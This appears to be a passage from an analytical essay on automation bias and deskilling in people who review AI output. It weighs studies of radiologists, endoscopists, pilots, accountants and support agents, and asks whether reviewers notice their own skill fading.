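For *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked on a standard scale. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each one. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The radiologists chose the correct rating much less often when the suggestion was wrong:

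| Radiologists' experience | AI suggestion right | AI suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience seems to have helped, since the most experienced group got more than twice as many of these cases right as the least experienced. But the most experienced group had only five radiologists, and even they made many errors by following the AI. Every mammogram came with an AI suggestion, so the study doesn't show how often each group would have been right without one.

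The task was fairly close to reviewing, since the radiologists judged an AI's suggestion. But they also had the original image and only had to choose a rating, whereas the analyst would have to look for a mistake inside a long piece of work. The experiment involved only 50 images, so it also shows that people can miss errors without a long period of reviewing beforehand.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) found something similar among management consultants in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. In one part of the experiment, consultants had to use a spreadsheet and interview notes to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in. The researchers designed the task so that GPT-4 would tend to answer wrongly, because the spreadsheet looked complete but the interviews contained details that changed the conclusion.

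About 84% of consultants who worked without AI got the right answer, compared with 60% to 70% of those who used GPT-4. The researchers assigned people to the groups at random, so the difference came from using the AI that day, not from an earlier loss of skill. The consultants could use GPT-4 however they liked, and some probably asked it for ideas or copied its text instead of reviewing a finished answer. On other tasks, chosen to suit GPT-4, the consultants with AI did better work, and did it faster, than those without it. A current model might well solve the brand problem, but the result still shows that professionals using a capable AI can miss answers they could have reached alone.

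Later studies confirm that wrong advice harms experts' decisions, but they are less clear about whether experience protects against this. Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, studied 140 radiologists who read chest X-rays. Years of experience did not reliably predict how much a radiologist gained or lost from AI help. Inaccurate AI predictions had a strong negative effect on the radiologists' performance.

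In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) studied doctors who used a language model, which makes their study more relevant to current work. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, and each worked through six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. One group got sound advice throughout, while the other got advice with deliberate errors in three cases. The first group averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second averaged 73.3%. The doctors with flawed advice still did fairly well, so they must have resisted some of it, but their training didn't stop the errors from lowering their scores.

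None of these studies tested experts on a new pattern of errors after they had got used to another, so they don't show whether months of reviewing would have made the experts worse at spotting something new. But they make missed errors harder to interpret, because a radiologist can miss an AI's mistake with her skills intact. Similarly, an analyst who misses one after an update hasn't necessarily forgotten anything about pricing.

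### When errors are rare or the AI is steady

The analyst might also miss new errors simply because they are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures, much as airport staff search X-rays of bags. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. They gave up searching sooner when they rarely found anything.

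Something similar happens to trained professionals. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't See It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped mammograms into radiologists' ordinary screening work, where cancer is rare, and the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in them. When radiologists read the same mammograms in a session where half of the cases had cancer, they missed 12%. Differences in the cases can't explain the gap, because the images were the same both times.

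If reviewing works the same way, the analyst will catch a smaller share of errors as the AI improves, even if she forgets nothing. She could still miss fewer errors in total. In Wolfe and colleagues' task, a person checking 1,000 pictures would miss about 35 tools if half the pictures contained one, and about three if 1% did. An employer might reasonably prefer the more accurate AI even though reviewers catch a smaller share of its errors, unless the errors they miss are especially serious.

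However, looking for a tool in a picture is different from judging whether an analysis makes sense. Part of the effect may come from answering too quickly. In a similar search task, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that people missed few rare targets if they could correct their last answer. A reviewer who can reopen an analysis before approving it may do better than Wolfe's results suggest.

An AI that performs steadily can also make people less attentive. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested this with a flight simulator in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*. People steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored for faults, and they had to catch any it missed. For some people the system's reliability stayed the same, and for others it alternated between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, those with the steady system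 were much worse at catching the missed faults.

People caught faults very well when monitoring was their only task, whether the system was steady or not. An analyst who reviews one analysis at a time without interruption may therefore stay alert. She is more at risk of missing errors if she is also answering emails, attending meetings and directing three AI agents. However, the experiment consisted of several short sessions rather than months of work.

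Inattention affects familiar and unfamiliar errors alike. If the analyst starts to miss the promotion-week errors too, she is probably tired, distracted or rushed, because she knows those errors well. If she still catches nearly all the familiar errors but misses the new ones, it is more likely that her expectations about the AI's errors are misleading her, or that she has lost pricing knowledge, than that she is inattentive.

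### An experiment that could separate the causes

Suppose the chain reruns its six-month trial of 90 analysts with different, randomly assigned groups. One group reviews analyses from an AI system that regularly leaves promotion weeks in the data. Another reviews analyses from a system that regularly misreads sold-out weeks. The rest build analyses without AI.

Afterwards, everyone judges the same set of finished analyses without AI help. Some contain the promotion-week error, some the sold-out-week error, and some are sound. Each error is familiar to one group of reviewers and new to the other, so the researchers can separate the effect of familiarity from how hard each error is to spot.

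For each analysis, the researchers choose at random whether to tell reviewers that it came from their usual AI or from one they have never used. If a reviewer has a misleading idea of the errors her usual AI makes, she should miss more new errors when she thinks that AI did the analysis. If she instead trusts every AI too much, the label should make little difference to how many she misses.

When a reviewer approves a flawed analysis, the researchers tell her that it contains an error and give her more time. If she still can't find it, they show her the weeks concerned and ask whether the analysis treated them correctly, and why. The likely results for an unfamiliar error would be:

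| Main cause of the miss | Analysis said to be from her usual AI | Analysis said to be from an unknown AI | After learning there is an error | After seeing the weeks concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inattention | Misses it | Misses it | Finds it | Can explain it |
| Misleading model of the AI's errors | Misses it | Often finds it | May still look in the wrong place | Can explain it |
| Lost knowledge of pricing | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Can't explain it |

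To interpret the bottom row, the researchers need to compare the reviewers with the analysts who went on building. If neither group can explain the error, it may be too difficult for anyone at the chain, in which case the reviewers haven't lost anything. If only the builders can explain it, the reviewers have probably lost knowledge that practice would have preserved. The researchers could also give some analysts a set with many errors and others a set with few, to see how much more often analysts miss errors when they are rare.

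The causes would often overlap. An analyst might look in the wrong place because she is in a hurry, then only partly understand the problem when she sees it. An unfamiliar AI might also make her more careful in general, which would look like evidence that her model of the usual AI had misled her. The researchers could check for this by comparing how often she caught familiar errors under each label, since greater care should help her catch those too.

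The chain could run a simpler test than the whole experiment. When someone discovers that an update has introduced the sold-out-week error, a manager could return a few affected analyses to the people who approved them, with those weeks marked. If most of the reviewers can explain the mistake immediately, a refresher course in pricing is unlikely to prevent the next mistake.

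## Whether professionals who work with AI lose their unaided skill

Some professionals have had to work without their usual machine because a clinic switched it off on certain days, a firm withdrew it or it broke down. Their work then shows how much unaided skill they had left. But most of the studies measure production skill, and few of their participants spent their days reviewing as the pricing analyst does.

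### Experienced endoscopists in Poland

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist uses a camera to search the patient's large intestine for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of an endoscopist's performance is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. Some clinics now use an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the live video.

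Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021. From then on, the system switched on or off automatically depending on the date of the patient's appointment. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the system arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it.

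The doctors' unaided adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients. The fall could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience, so a failure to learn the skill in the first place can't explain the fall.

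The doctors judged each spot the AI marked, but they also carried out the whole examination and had to search for anything it missed, so their work was quite different from reviewing AI output. The analyst would be in a similar position if she still built every analysis herself while a program highlighted weeks that looked odd.

The doctors seem more likely to have changed their habits than to have forgotten how to find adenomas. After the AI arrived, they still did 648 of their 1,382 colonoscopies (47%) without it, and people who perform a task that often don't usually forget how to do it within three months. A doctor used to the AI's marks may search the screen less actively when working without them.

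Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they have to decide without it. They cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was on. If this explains the fall in unaided performance, the doctors kept their skill but used less of it, and a reminder to search carefully might have helped more than retraining.

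### Problems with the Polish study

The study had no comparison group of similar centres that never installed AI, so it cannot show whether detection rates fell there too. During the study, on 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme. This freed up appointments for patients on the waiting list, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards. Patients who could wait may have been less likely to have adenomas than those the doctors had seen earlier.

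Critics have also pointed out that the patients differed in ways that affect detection. After the AI arrived, the median age was 59 instead of 62, and 45.4% of patients were men, up from 38.0%. Doctors find adenomas more often in men, so the second change should have raised the detection rate. The change in age would have lowered it, because doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and only 14.8% of younger ones. But for age alone to explain a six-point fall, the share of patients aged 60 or over would have had to drop by about 29 percentage points:

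6 ÷ (35.6 − 14.8) ≈ 0.29

A three-year change in median age is unlikely to explain so large a drop, and adjusting for age group and sex left the result almost unchanged. A change in why patients came is harder to rule out, because the reason for the examination was missing from the records of 35% of the earlier patients and 40% of the later ones.

The results from days with AI are also puzzling. The doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, down from 28.4% before they had any AI. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised detection by about 8 points. If the doctors and patients had stayed the same and the AI had helped that much, the rate would have been about 36%. Perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas, or the doctors searched so much less carefully that the AI couldn't make up for it. The difference between 28.4% and 25.3% could also be due to chance.

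*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* summarises another criticism as well as the differences between patients: the study didn't report withdrawal times, the time each doctor spends looking while pulling the camera out. A doctor who hurries will miss more adenomas even if their skill hasn't changed. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on this, so they can't show whether the doctors sped up.

Critics also argue that skill loss should have affected other measures, but there was no statistically significant fall in the number of adenomas found per colonoscopy or in the number of advanced adenomas, which are larger or more abnormal. The argument about adenomas per colonoscopy is weak. That number fell from 0.54 to 0.43, or by about 20%, which is close to the 21% fall in the detection rate, but it varies too much between patients for a study of this size to rule out chance.

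The detection rate for advanced adenomas is a better reason for doubt, because it barely changed, from 0.062 per colonoscopy before to 0.063 after. The doctors may have missed only small growths, which matter less to patients. But advanced adenomas are so rare that the study might not have detected a fall of nearly half.

Most of the decline came from the two centres that started with the highest detection rates. Their combined rate fell from 34.6% to 24.6%, while the other two centres' rate fell from 22.3% to 19.7%. After an unusually good three months, a centre will tend to do worse in the next three, whatever equipment it uses. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. The split between male and female doctors looks similar. The five women's rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, and the 14 men's rate fell from 25.2% to the same 22.4%.

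In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) interpreted its results more favourably. They suggested that doctors who can rely on AI to spot growths might shift their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole lining of the intestine or deciding which growths matter. They call this "skill reallocation", and consider it unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is missing or wrong. Such a shift is possible, but the study didn't measure whether the doctors had improved at anything else. Budzyń and two of his co-authors replied that their work was meant to generate hypotheses, and asked for trials to test whether the effect is real.

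### Later colonoscopy studies

Yuichi Mori, who worked on the Polish study, also helped run a Norwegian trial that tested doctors after they had stopped using AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), 13 endoscopists at three clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial measured how often they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. A polyp is a growth of any kind, so these rates aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

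| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced Norwegian doctors finished about one point below where they had started. The difference could easily be chance, but the trial was too imprecise to rule out a fall to about 23%, which would be nearly as large as the Polish one. The AI also didn't help these doctors find more polyps. If they mostly ignored it, they had little opportunity to become dependent on it.

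The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI and seemed to keep some of the gain in the last phase. But their patients in that phase were older and differed in other ways, and after adjusting for these differences the researchers found almost no change from the first phase. Some of these doctors also did very few colonoscopies in the last phase, one of them only 14.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing may explain why their result differs from the Polish one. The Polish doctors did their unaided work while still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. A bad habit that AI encourages might disappear once doctors stop using it. If so, a hospital that gives up AI altogether would have less reason to worry than one where the AI occasionally fails.

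Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, also found no decline in unaided detection at a Japanese centre that put AI in half of its examination rooms. They studied 4,712 colonoscopies over three years, matching patients in rooms with AI to similar patients in rooms without it. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the centre introduced AI got better at finding them without it, while the others showed no significant change.

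The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* called this the first robust evidence that long-term use doesn't deskill endoscopists. "Robust" seems too strong. The editorial notes that the study covered a single centre and that the research team included people who developed the AI system. Doctors could also have improved for other reasons over three years, which could hide a loss of unaided skill.

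A 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, looked for direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after using AI and found only the Polish study. That study is good reason to run a larger trial with a proper comparison group, but not yet to believe that three months with AI made experienced doctors worse at their job.

### Airline pilots

Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer, and they spend most of a flight monitoring it. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots on routine and unusual scenarios in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. Sometimes the automation flew the plane. At other times, the pilots held the controls and either followed the computer's directions or worked out where to go from the instruments alone. The researchers recorded how often the pilots strayed significantly from the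 correct speed, altitude or course.

The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the plane by hand reasonably well. *Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) reports that they had more trouble with the thinking involved in flying, such as tracking the plane's position without a map display. Without automation, pilots have to keep in mind where they are, where they are going and where they ought to be, and update this as they fly. Casner told Inside Science that this was "flat-out intellectual work" and that the more worrying problems appeared there.

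This pattern matters for reviewers because their skill consists almost entirely of thinking. If the analyst goes back to building analyses after a few years, she may quickly remember how to use the software but have more difficulty deciding which weeks to remove or noticing that an estimate makes no sense. She needs some of the same judgement to review. If thinking skills fade faster than physical ones, there is less reason to hope that expertise in pricing will last without practice.

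But the pilots' difficulties don't prove that their skills had declined. Casner and colleagues tested 16 pilots once, with no scores from before these pilots began using automation and no comparison group that had kept flying without it. Tracking a plane's position may be harder than holding it level, even for pilots in full practice. Pilots also usually take off and land by hand, which may have preserved their control skills.

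Research from the 1970s makes a real loss of skill more plausible, because it found a similar pattern in pilots who had taken a break from flying. They largely kept the physical skills they had learned well, but within a few months they were significantly worse at tasks such as remembering procedures and keeping track of where they were.

The pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on the thinking tasks. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots may retain these skills better if they actively supervise the automation. The finding offers some support for the view that reviewing maintains expertise, at least when the reviewer pays attention. However, better pilots may be more attentive for other reasons, so the link doesn't show that attention preserved their skills.

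Monitoring is closer to reviewing than the endoscopists' work was. But a pilot, like Bainbridge's plant operators, mostly watches a process that goes as planned, while the analyst has to judge a new piece of work each time.

### Accountants who lost their software

In accounting, a company's fixed assets are things it owns and uses for years, such as machines and buildings. Accountants spread the cost of each one over its useful life. If a company buys a machine for €12,000 and expects to use it for six years, they might record a cost of €2,000 a year. They have to revise these amounts if the company sells the machine early or changes its estimate of how long it will last. The work gets complicated when a client owns thousands of assets.

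In *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018) studied accountants who lost a system that had automated some of their work for more than ten years. The system didn't involve AI. According to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026), the accountants had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. UQ SchoolsNet's *AI and skillsets* (2024) reports that they struggled to do the work by hand, which caused significant disruption for clients. The accountants and their firm had to find ways to recover.

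Of the professionals discussed here, these accountants are the clearest example of people losing a skill they had stopped using. They had not practiced the skill for years, whereas the Polish endoscopists went without practice for only part of each week. The accountants' work also required no physical skill, which makes it more like the analyst's.

Still, this is a case study of one firm, and it can't show how much skill each person lost, because nobody had tested the accountants before the software arrived. Some of those who struggled may have joined later and never learned to work by hand, which would be never-skilling. The firm may also have lost the spreadsheets, checklists and routines it once used. Rebuilding those while serving clients would be hard even for an accountant who had forgotten nothing.

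The accountants were supposed to check the software's output, but they may not have done so very carefully. In a fuller study of the case, *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), Rinta-Kahila and colleagues argue that growing reliance on the software made the staff and the firm complacent. The staff became less aware of what the software was doing, worked less to maintain their competence and took less care in assessing its output. According to this account, the accountants lost skill partly because they had stopped reviewing properly. The case is therefore better evidence about an analyst who approves whatever she receives than about one who works through every estimate.

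Some tests of accountants and auditors suggest that the design of the software also affects skill. Rinta-Kahila told iTnews that, in experiments, people with more restrictive systems were less skilled. Users of such systems make few decisions themselves, so they get little practice.

### Translators who correct machine translation

Translators who correct machine translations do a job much closer to the analyst's. In this work, called post-editing, they compare the software's translation with the original and fix what is wrong. Many of them used to translate from scratch, so, like the analyst, they have moved from producing to reviewing.

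Post-editors may keep more of their skill than the accountants did, because they have the original text in front of them and can usually check a sentence by translating it in their heads. They also have to produce a better phrase each time they replace a bad one. But a translator who starts from the machine's sentence may stop looking for other ways to construct it. She could become good at fixing stiff phrasing and worse at starting a translation from scratch.

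To find out which happens, researchers would have to run a trial like the imagined one of 90 analysts, but with translators. Post-editing speed and the quality of the corrected text wouldn't answer the question, because both depend on the machine. Asking translators whether they feel less able wouldn't answer it either. Translators' work is a good example of what reviewing involves, but until such measurements are available, it provides no evidence about how reviewing affects skill.

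### Customer-support agents during outages

The best evidence that people can gain skill from an AI at work comes from Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's study of customer-support agents at a single firm. An AI suggested replies during live conversations, and the agents kept part of their productivity gain when it went down. Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, adds that newer and less skilled agents gained the most, and that less experienced agents seemed to adopt stronger agents' ways of communicating.

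This work has much in common with reviewing. The agent reads a suggestion and decides whether to send, change or ignore it. She then sees how the customer responds, often within a minute, far sooner than the analyst sees any sales figures.

Outages are a useful test because nobody chose them to suit the research. An agent who can only copy suggestions should slow down when the suggestions stop. But the firm didn't design an experiment on lasting skill, and Tsipursky calls this part of the evidence suggestive. Outages may also differ from normal days in other ways, for example if agents postpone difficult cases until the system works again.

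The main measure was how many issues agents resolved per hour, not how well they could judge a reply. An agent could learn to handle refunds politely and efficiently without getting better at noticing when the AI misstates the refund policy. The result shows that working with AI suggestions can build production skill, but not whether agents would catch a new kind of failure.

The study also provides little evidence about experts. New agents can learn a lot from an assistant that suggests good replies, but agents who already write good replies have less to gain. Their skill might decline over several years of editing suggestions, and a study like this might not detect it.

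### Why the results differ

Studies do not consistently show that AI teaches beginners and makes experts worse. New support agents kept some of their gains, while experienced endoscopists and accountants seemed to lose skill, which fits that pattern. But in Japan, the doctors who improved without AI were those who had already been good at finding adenomas. In Norway, less experienced doctors did better with AI but showed no clear lasting gain. Shen and Tamkin's engineers were beginners at Trio, and those with AI learned less than those without it.

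What the AI shows people may matter more. A support agent sees a complete reply that she can use again with the next customer. An endoscopist sees a mark around one suspicious spot. The next patient's adenoma will be somewhere else and may look different, and the mark doesn't show her how to search for it. She could still learn from the mark, particularly if it reveals a growth she had overlooked, but she has to work out the lesson herself.

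If this is right, the analyst will learn more from an AI that explains its method than from one that only recommends a price, because she can use the method again without the AI.

An AI explanation can also teach its reader something false. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which medical students diagnosed cases less accurately after reading misleading AI explanations than with no explanation. Their confidence also stopped matching how often they were right. Beginners have less knowledge than experts to help them reject a bad explanation, and may adopt it as a method.

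Tsipursky suggests that people also learn more when they have to act on the AI's suggestion and then see the result. Unlike a pupil who copies a solution, a support agent who edits a reply and sees the customer calm down gets feedback on her own decision. But this hypothesis still needs testing, because the studies didn't vary these conditions separately and support agents differ from pupils in many other ways.

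Ordinary skill decay, in which people lose skills they don't practice, also explains some of the results. The accountants had relied on their software for over a decade and had serious trouble without it. The pilots still flew by hand for short periods and could control the plane, but they had more trouble with the navigation that automation normally handled.

Lack of practice doesn't explain the Polish endoscopists' decline well, because they did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI and still found fewer adenomas. The experienced Norwegian doctors used AI throughout a phase averaging about 180 colonoscopies each and showed no clear loss afterwards. If lack of practice had caused the Polish decline, the Norwegian doctors would be expected to lose at least as much skill. A temporary lapse in attention or a change in the patients would explain the difference better.

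What an employer should do depends on why people do worse without AI. If they have got used to waiting for it, they may recover within days once they know that it is off. If they have forgotten how to do the work, as the accountants apparently had, they will need to relearn it. A single bad result on the first day without AI can't distinguish between the two, but repeated tests over the next few weeks could, because people who had only got used to waiting would improve quickly without being taught.

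The analyst is more like the accountants than the endoscopists. She has stopped building analyses completely, and her new job never requires her to build one. After ten years, she would probably struggle to do it by hand, although a single case study can't show how badly.

None of these studies tested whether professionals who had used AI for a long time could still judge finished work without it. The detection rate, the simulator flight, the disrupted accounting department and the number of issues resolved per hour all show how well people do the work themselves. Even people who did badly on these measures may have kept their skill at judging it.

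## Whether reviewers can tell that their skill is fading

An analyst who knows her skill is fading can take a refresher course, slow down or ask a colleague to check difficult cases. The loss does more harm if she thinks she is as skilled as she was three years ago. The erosion argument predicts that she will keep believing this until the AI fails in a new way.

### Why the loss might go unnoticed

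When the analyst built analyses herself, she got stuck if she forgot a method. She might realise she couldn't remember how to separate the effect of a price change from that of the season, and look it up. Now she receives a finished analysis whether or not she could have made it.

Macnamara and colleagues argue in *Does Using Artificial Intelligence Assistance Accelerate Skill Decay and Hinder Skill Development Without Performers' Awareness?* (2024) that AI assistance can hide skill decay from the person it affects. If the work stays good because the AI is good, an expert has little reason to suspect that she is contributing less to it. Their argument is theoretical, and they did not test it. Kevin Crowston, an information scientist, told Scientific American that people who perform well with AI are "basically borrowing skills from the AI". Some may not realise this. *A Scoping Review of the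 Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) cites research suggesting that people who rely on an outside system can mistake what it tells them for their own knowledge.

AI output is also easy to read, and people tend to mistake ease of reading for understanding. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) cites work by Koriat and Bjork, who found that people were strongly overconfident when material felt fluent. Spinellis connects this to the "illusion of explanatory depth", people's belief that they understand how things work in much more detail than they do. In the original study, researchers asked students to explain devices such as a sewing machine and a can opener. People overestimated their understanding more for explanations than for facts or procedures.

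A reviewer mostly needs to understand explanations. The analyst may read that the AI removed the promotion weeks "to avoid bias" and accept this. She would find out whether she still understands the reason only if someone asked her whether including those weeks would bias the result upward or downward.

She gets no warning from the errors she misses, either. Suppose the AI gets ten analyses wrong each month and she catches nine of them. Two years later it still gets ten wrong, but she catches five. She sees only that she sends back fewer analyses than before, which she would also see if the AI had improved. She will probably believe it has, since software companies tend to announce improvements with every update. Her confidence may even grow, as Sutter argues it does in people who never learn which reports contained errors.

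A reviewer who works through each estimate seems likely to notice her skill fading, because ordinary reviews would become harder and she would get stuck as she did in the old job. But if she approves analyses because the usual mistakes are absent, her reviews will feel as easy as ever.

People with little skill at a task often lack the knowledge to see how badly they are doing it. In a study by Kruger and Dunning, students in the bottom quarter placed themselves at the 62nd percentile on average, about 50 points too high. Part of that gap would appear on any imperfect test, because the lowest scorers include some people who had a bad day. The study also compared different people at one time, so it doesn't show how self-judgement changes as one person's skill fades. Unlike a beginner, the analyst used to be good at pricing and may remember what it was like to know the answer.

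### Results with AI as a guide to results without it

If people judge their ability by how well their work is going, they will overestimate that ability whenever the AI does part of the work. Two recent experiments give some idea of how large the error would be.

In the logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, participants used five clues to put six objects in order. They worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes in which some could ask an AI for help, then alone again. Each request revealed the correct position of one object and lowered the participant's score by a fraction of a point. The final analysis covered 124 people, 42 of whom never had access to the AI.

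The researchers used people's speed in the middle phase to predict their speed in the last one. For people who had asked for help, the prediction was too high by an average of 0.22 correctly placed objects a minute, or about 6% of their actual 3.42. For everyone else, who averaged 3.86, it was too low by 0.15. A manager who judged staff by their output with AI would make the same kind of mistake. But the overestimate came from a statistical model. The paper doesn't report participants' own predictions, so it doesn't show whether they overestimated themselves.

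The gap between 3.42 and 3.86 is also weak evidence that asking for help held people back, because those who found the puzzles hard may have asked more. Comparing randomly assigned groups avoids this problem. From the first phase to the last, people without AI sped up by 1.95 objects a minute and people with the cheapest AI help by 1.32, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups improved, so the experiment shows at most that some people learned less, and nobody in it was losing an old skill.

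For Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, 704 adults in the UK practised fractions and then took a test without AI. The table compares people who could ask an AI assistant for help during practice with people who couldn't:

| | Correct in practice | Correct in the unaided test | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistant available | 77% | 62% | 15 points |
| No AI | 68% | 65% | 3 points |

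If people had expected to repeat their practice scores on the test, those with the assistant would have overestimated their test scores by an average of 15 points, compared with 3 points for those without it. Most of this difference came from the assistant raising practice scores. The gap between the two groups' test scores was small enough to be due to chance. So a person's results with AI can be a poor guide to their unaided ability even when the AI has done little or no harm to that ability.

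Some participants also got a message after each problem, describing how they had used the assistant and what that meant for their practice. These participants asked for complete answers less often and did better on the test. Perhaps they had not realised how much of the work they were handing over. But the messages may also have made them feel watched, or reminded them that a test was coming.

Neither task involved reviewing, because the AI supplied answers or parts of answers. Participants also saw the correct solution after every problem, while the analyst gets much less information about how she is doing.

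### What people believe about themselves

A few studies asked people directly. Maier and colleagues report that high-school pupils who did worse in their exam after unrestricted use of a GPT-4 tutor did not recognise the harm. This is the clearest sign that people can misjudge how AI has affected their unaided ability. But a pupil can't easily know what she would have scored if she had practised differently. The analyst has a better comparison, because she used to do the job.

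People also misjudge how well they do with AI. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Fernandes and colleagues in which AI raised people's scores by about 3 points, while people overestimated their scores by about 4. This is overconfidence about their results with AI, which is different from misjudging what they could do alone.

Experience with AI may not correct such mistakes. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found that people overestimated how much time and effort AI saved them on simple tasks, and that using AI made the misjudgement worse. If people misjudge time savings, which they could measure with a watch, they may well struggle to notice a slow change in their own knowledge.

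Only one of these studies followed confidence over several months. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and staff at a German institute of technology three times in about six months. Between the first round and the third, the share who used AI every day rose from 52% to 96%. The researchers asked people whether they could solve problems on their own and whether they could check that a solution was correct. For problems described as difficult, the shares who said yes were:

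| | Round 1 (21 people) | Round 2 (36 people) | Round 3 (23 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could solve it alone | 90.0% | 85.7% | 72.7% |
| Could check a solution | 85.7% | 91.4% | 68.1% |

If these answers reflect a real change, people became less sure of themselves as they used AI more. We wouldn't expect their confidence to fall if they were losing skill without noticing.

However, the samples were very small. The fall from 90.0% to 72.7% was from 18 out of 20 people to 16 out of 22. Some people left between rounds and others joined, and the share of students rose from 43% to 61%, which could have lowered confidence by itself. The researchers also never tested whether anyone could check a solution. Someone who said in the third round that she could no longer do it might have lost the skill, or she might have overestimated it six months earlier.

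Participants also attempted four mathematics problems, with ChatGPT if they wanted. On the hardest, which asked them to maximise a profit under several constraints, the share who thought their solution was correct rose from 64% to 94%. The share who got it right was 50% in the first round and 48% in the third, although one of the paper's tables gives the third-round figure as 13%. The two shares don't cover quite the same people, because the researchers say the question about correctness was for those who had used ChatGPT. Still, participants seem to have doubted their ability to check difficult work in general while trusting the particular answer in front of them. A reviewer could easily do the same, agreeing that people who rely on AI get rusty and then approving the next analysis without hesitation.

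Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed knowledge workers for *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* and found that people reported less critical thinking when they trusted the AI more. This suggests that people can notice when they are thinking less, at least when a researcher asks. But someone can think less about a task because the AI does it reliably, and still be able to do it. The answers were self-reports, so the survey can't show whether people judged their own effort correctly, let alone their skill.

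### Clinicians who worry about deskilling

In Wolters Kluwer's *2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report* (2026), 77% of 203 US doctors and 70% of 152 nurses said they were concerned about deskilling. Scientific American describes them as worried about losing their own skills, but the question printed in the report was only how concerned they were about deskilling. Of the patients surveyed, who have no clinical skills to lose, 68% also said they were concerned.

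In the same survey, 73% of clinicians were somewhat or very confident that they could tell whether an AI's answer was clinically valid without consulting another source. Since 74% were concerned about deskilling, at least 47% were both concerned and confident. Their confidence may be justified, because a doctor can worry about where her profession is heading and still have good judgement today. But the survey didn't test whether they could tell valid answers from invalid ones.

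The company's chief medical officer, Peter Bonis, told Healthcare Dive that the remaining quarter may understate how many clinicians would miss such errors. For example, an AI might cite one accurate study and leave out others that point to a different treatment. A doctor who checks the citation will find that it is real and supports the AI's claim. Wolters Kluwer sells its own AI product for clinical decisions, so it has a commercial interest in how reliable clinicians think other tools are.

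In a larger survey, the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 1,163 physicians rated their concern that AI would lead to a loss of skills. Seventy percent were somewhat or very concerned about students and residents (doctors still in training), 40% about their colleagues and 28% about themselves. Among early-career physicians, 35% were concerned about themselves, compared with 21% of those with over 30 years in practice.

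It makes sense to worry most about trainees, who may never learn to do what AI does for them. Worrying more about colleagues than about oneself is harder to justify, because these physicians are one another's colleagues. Some of them may be underestimating their own risk. But a physician with 25 colleagues might worry about two or three of them and reasonably think she isn't at similar risk. The survey can't show who is right, because it didn't measure skill.

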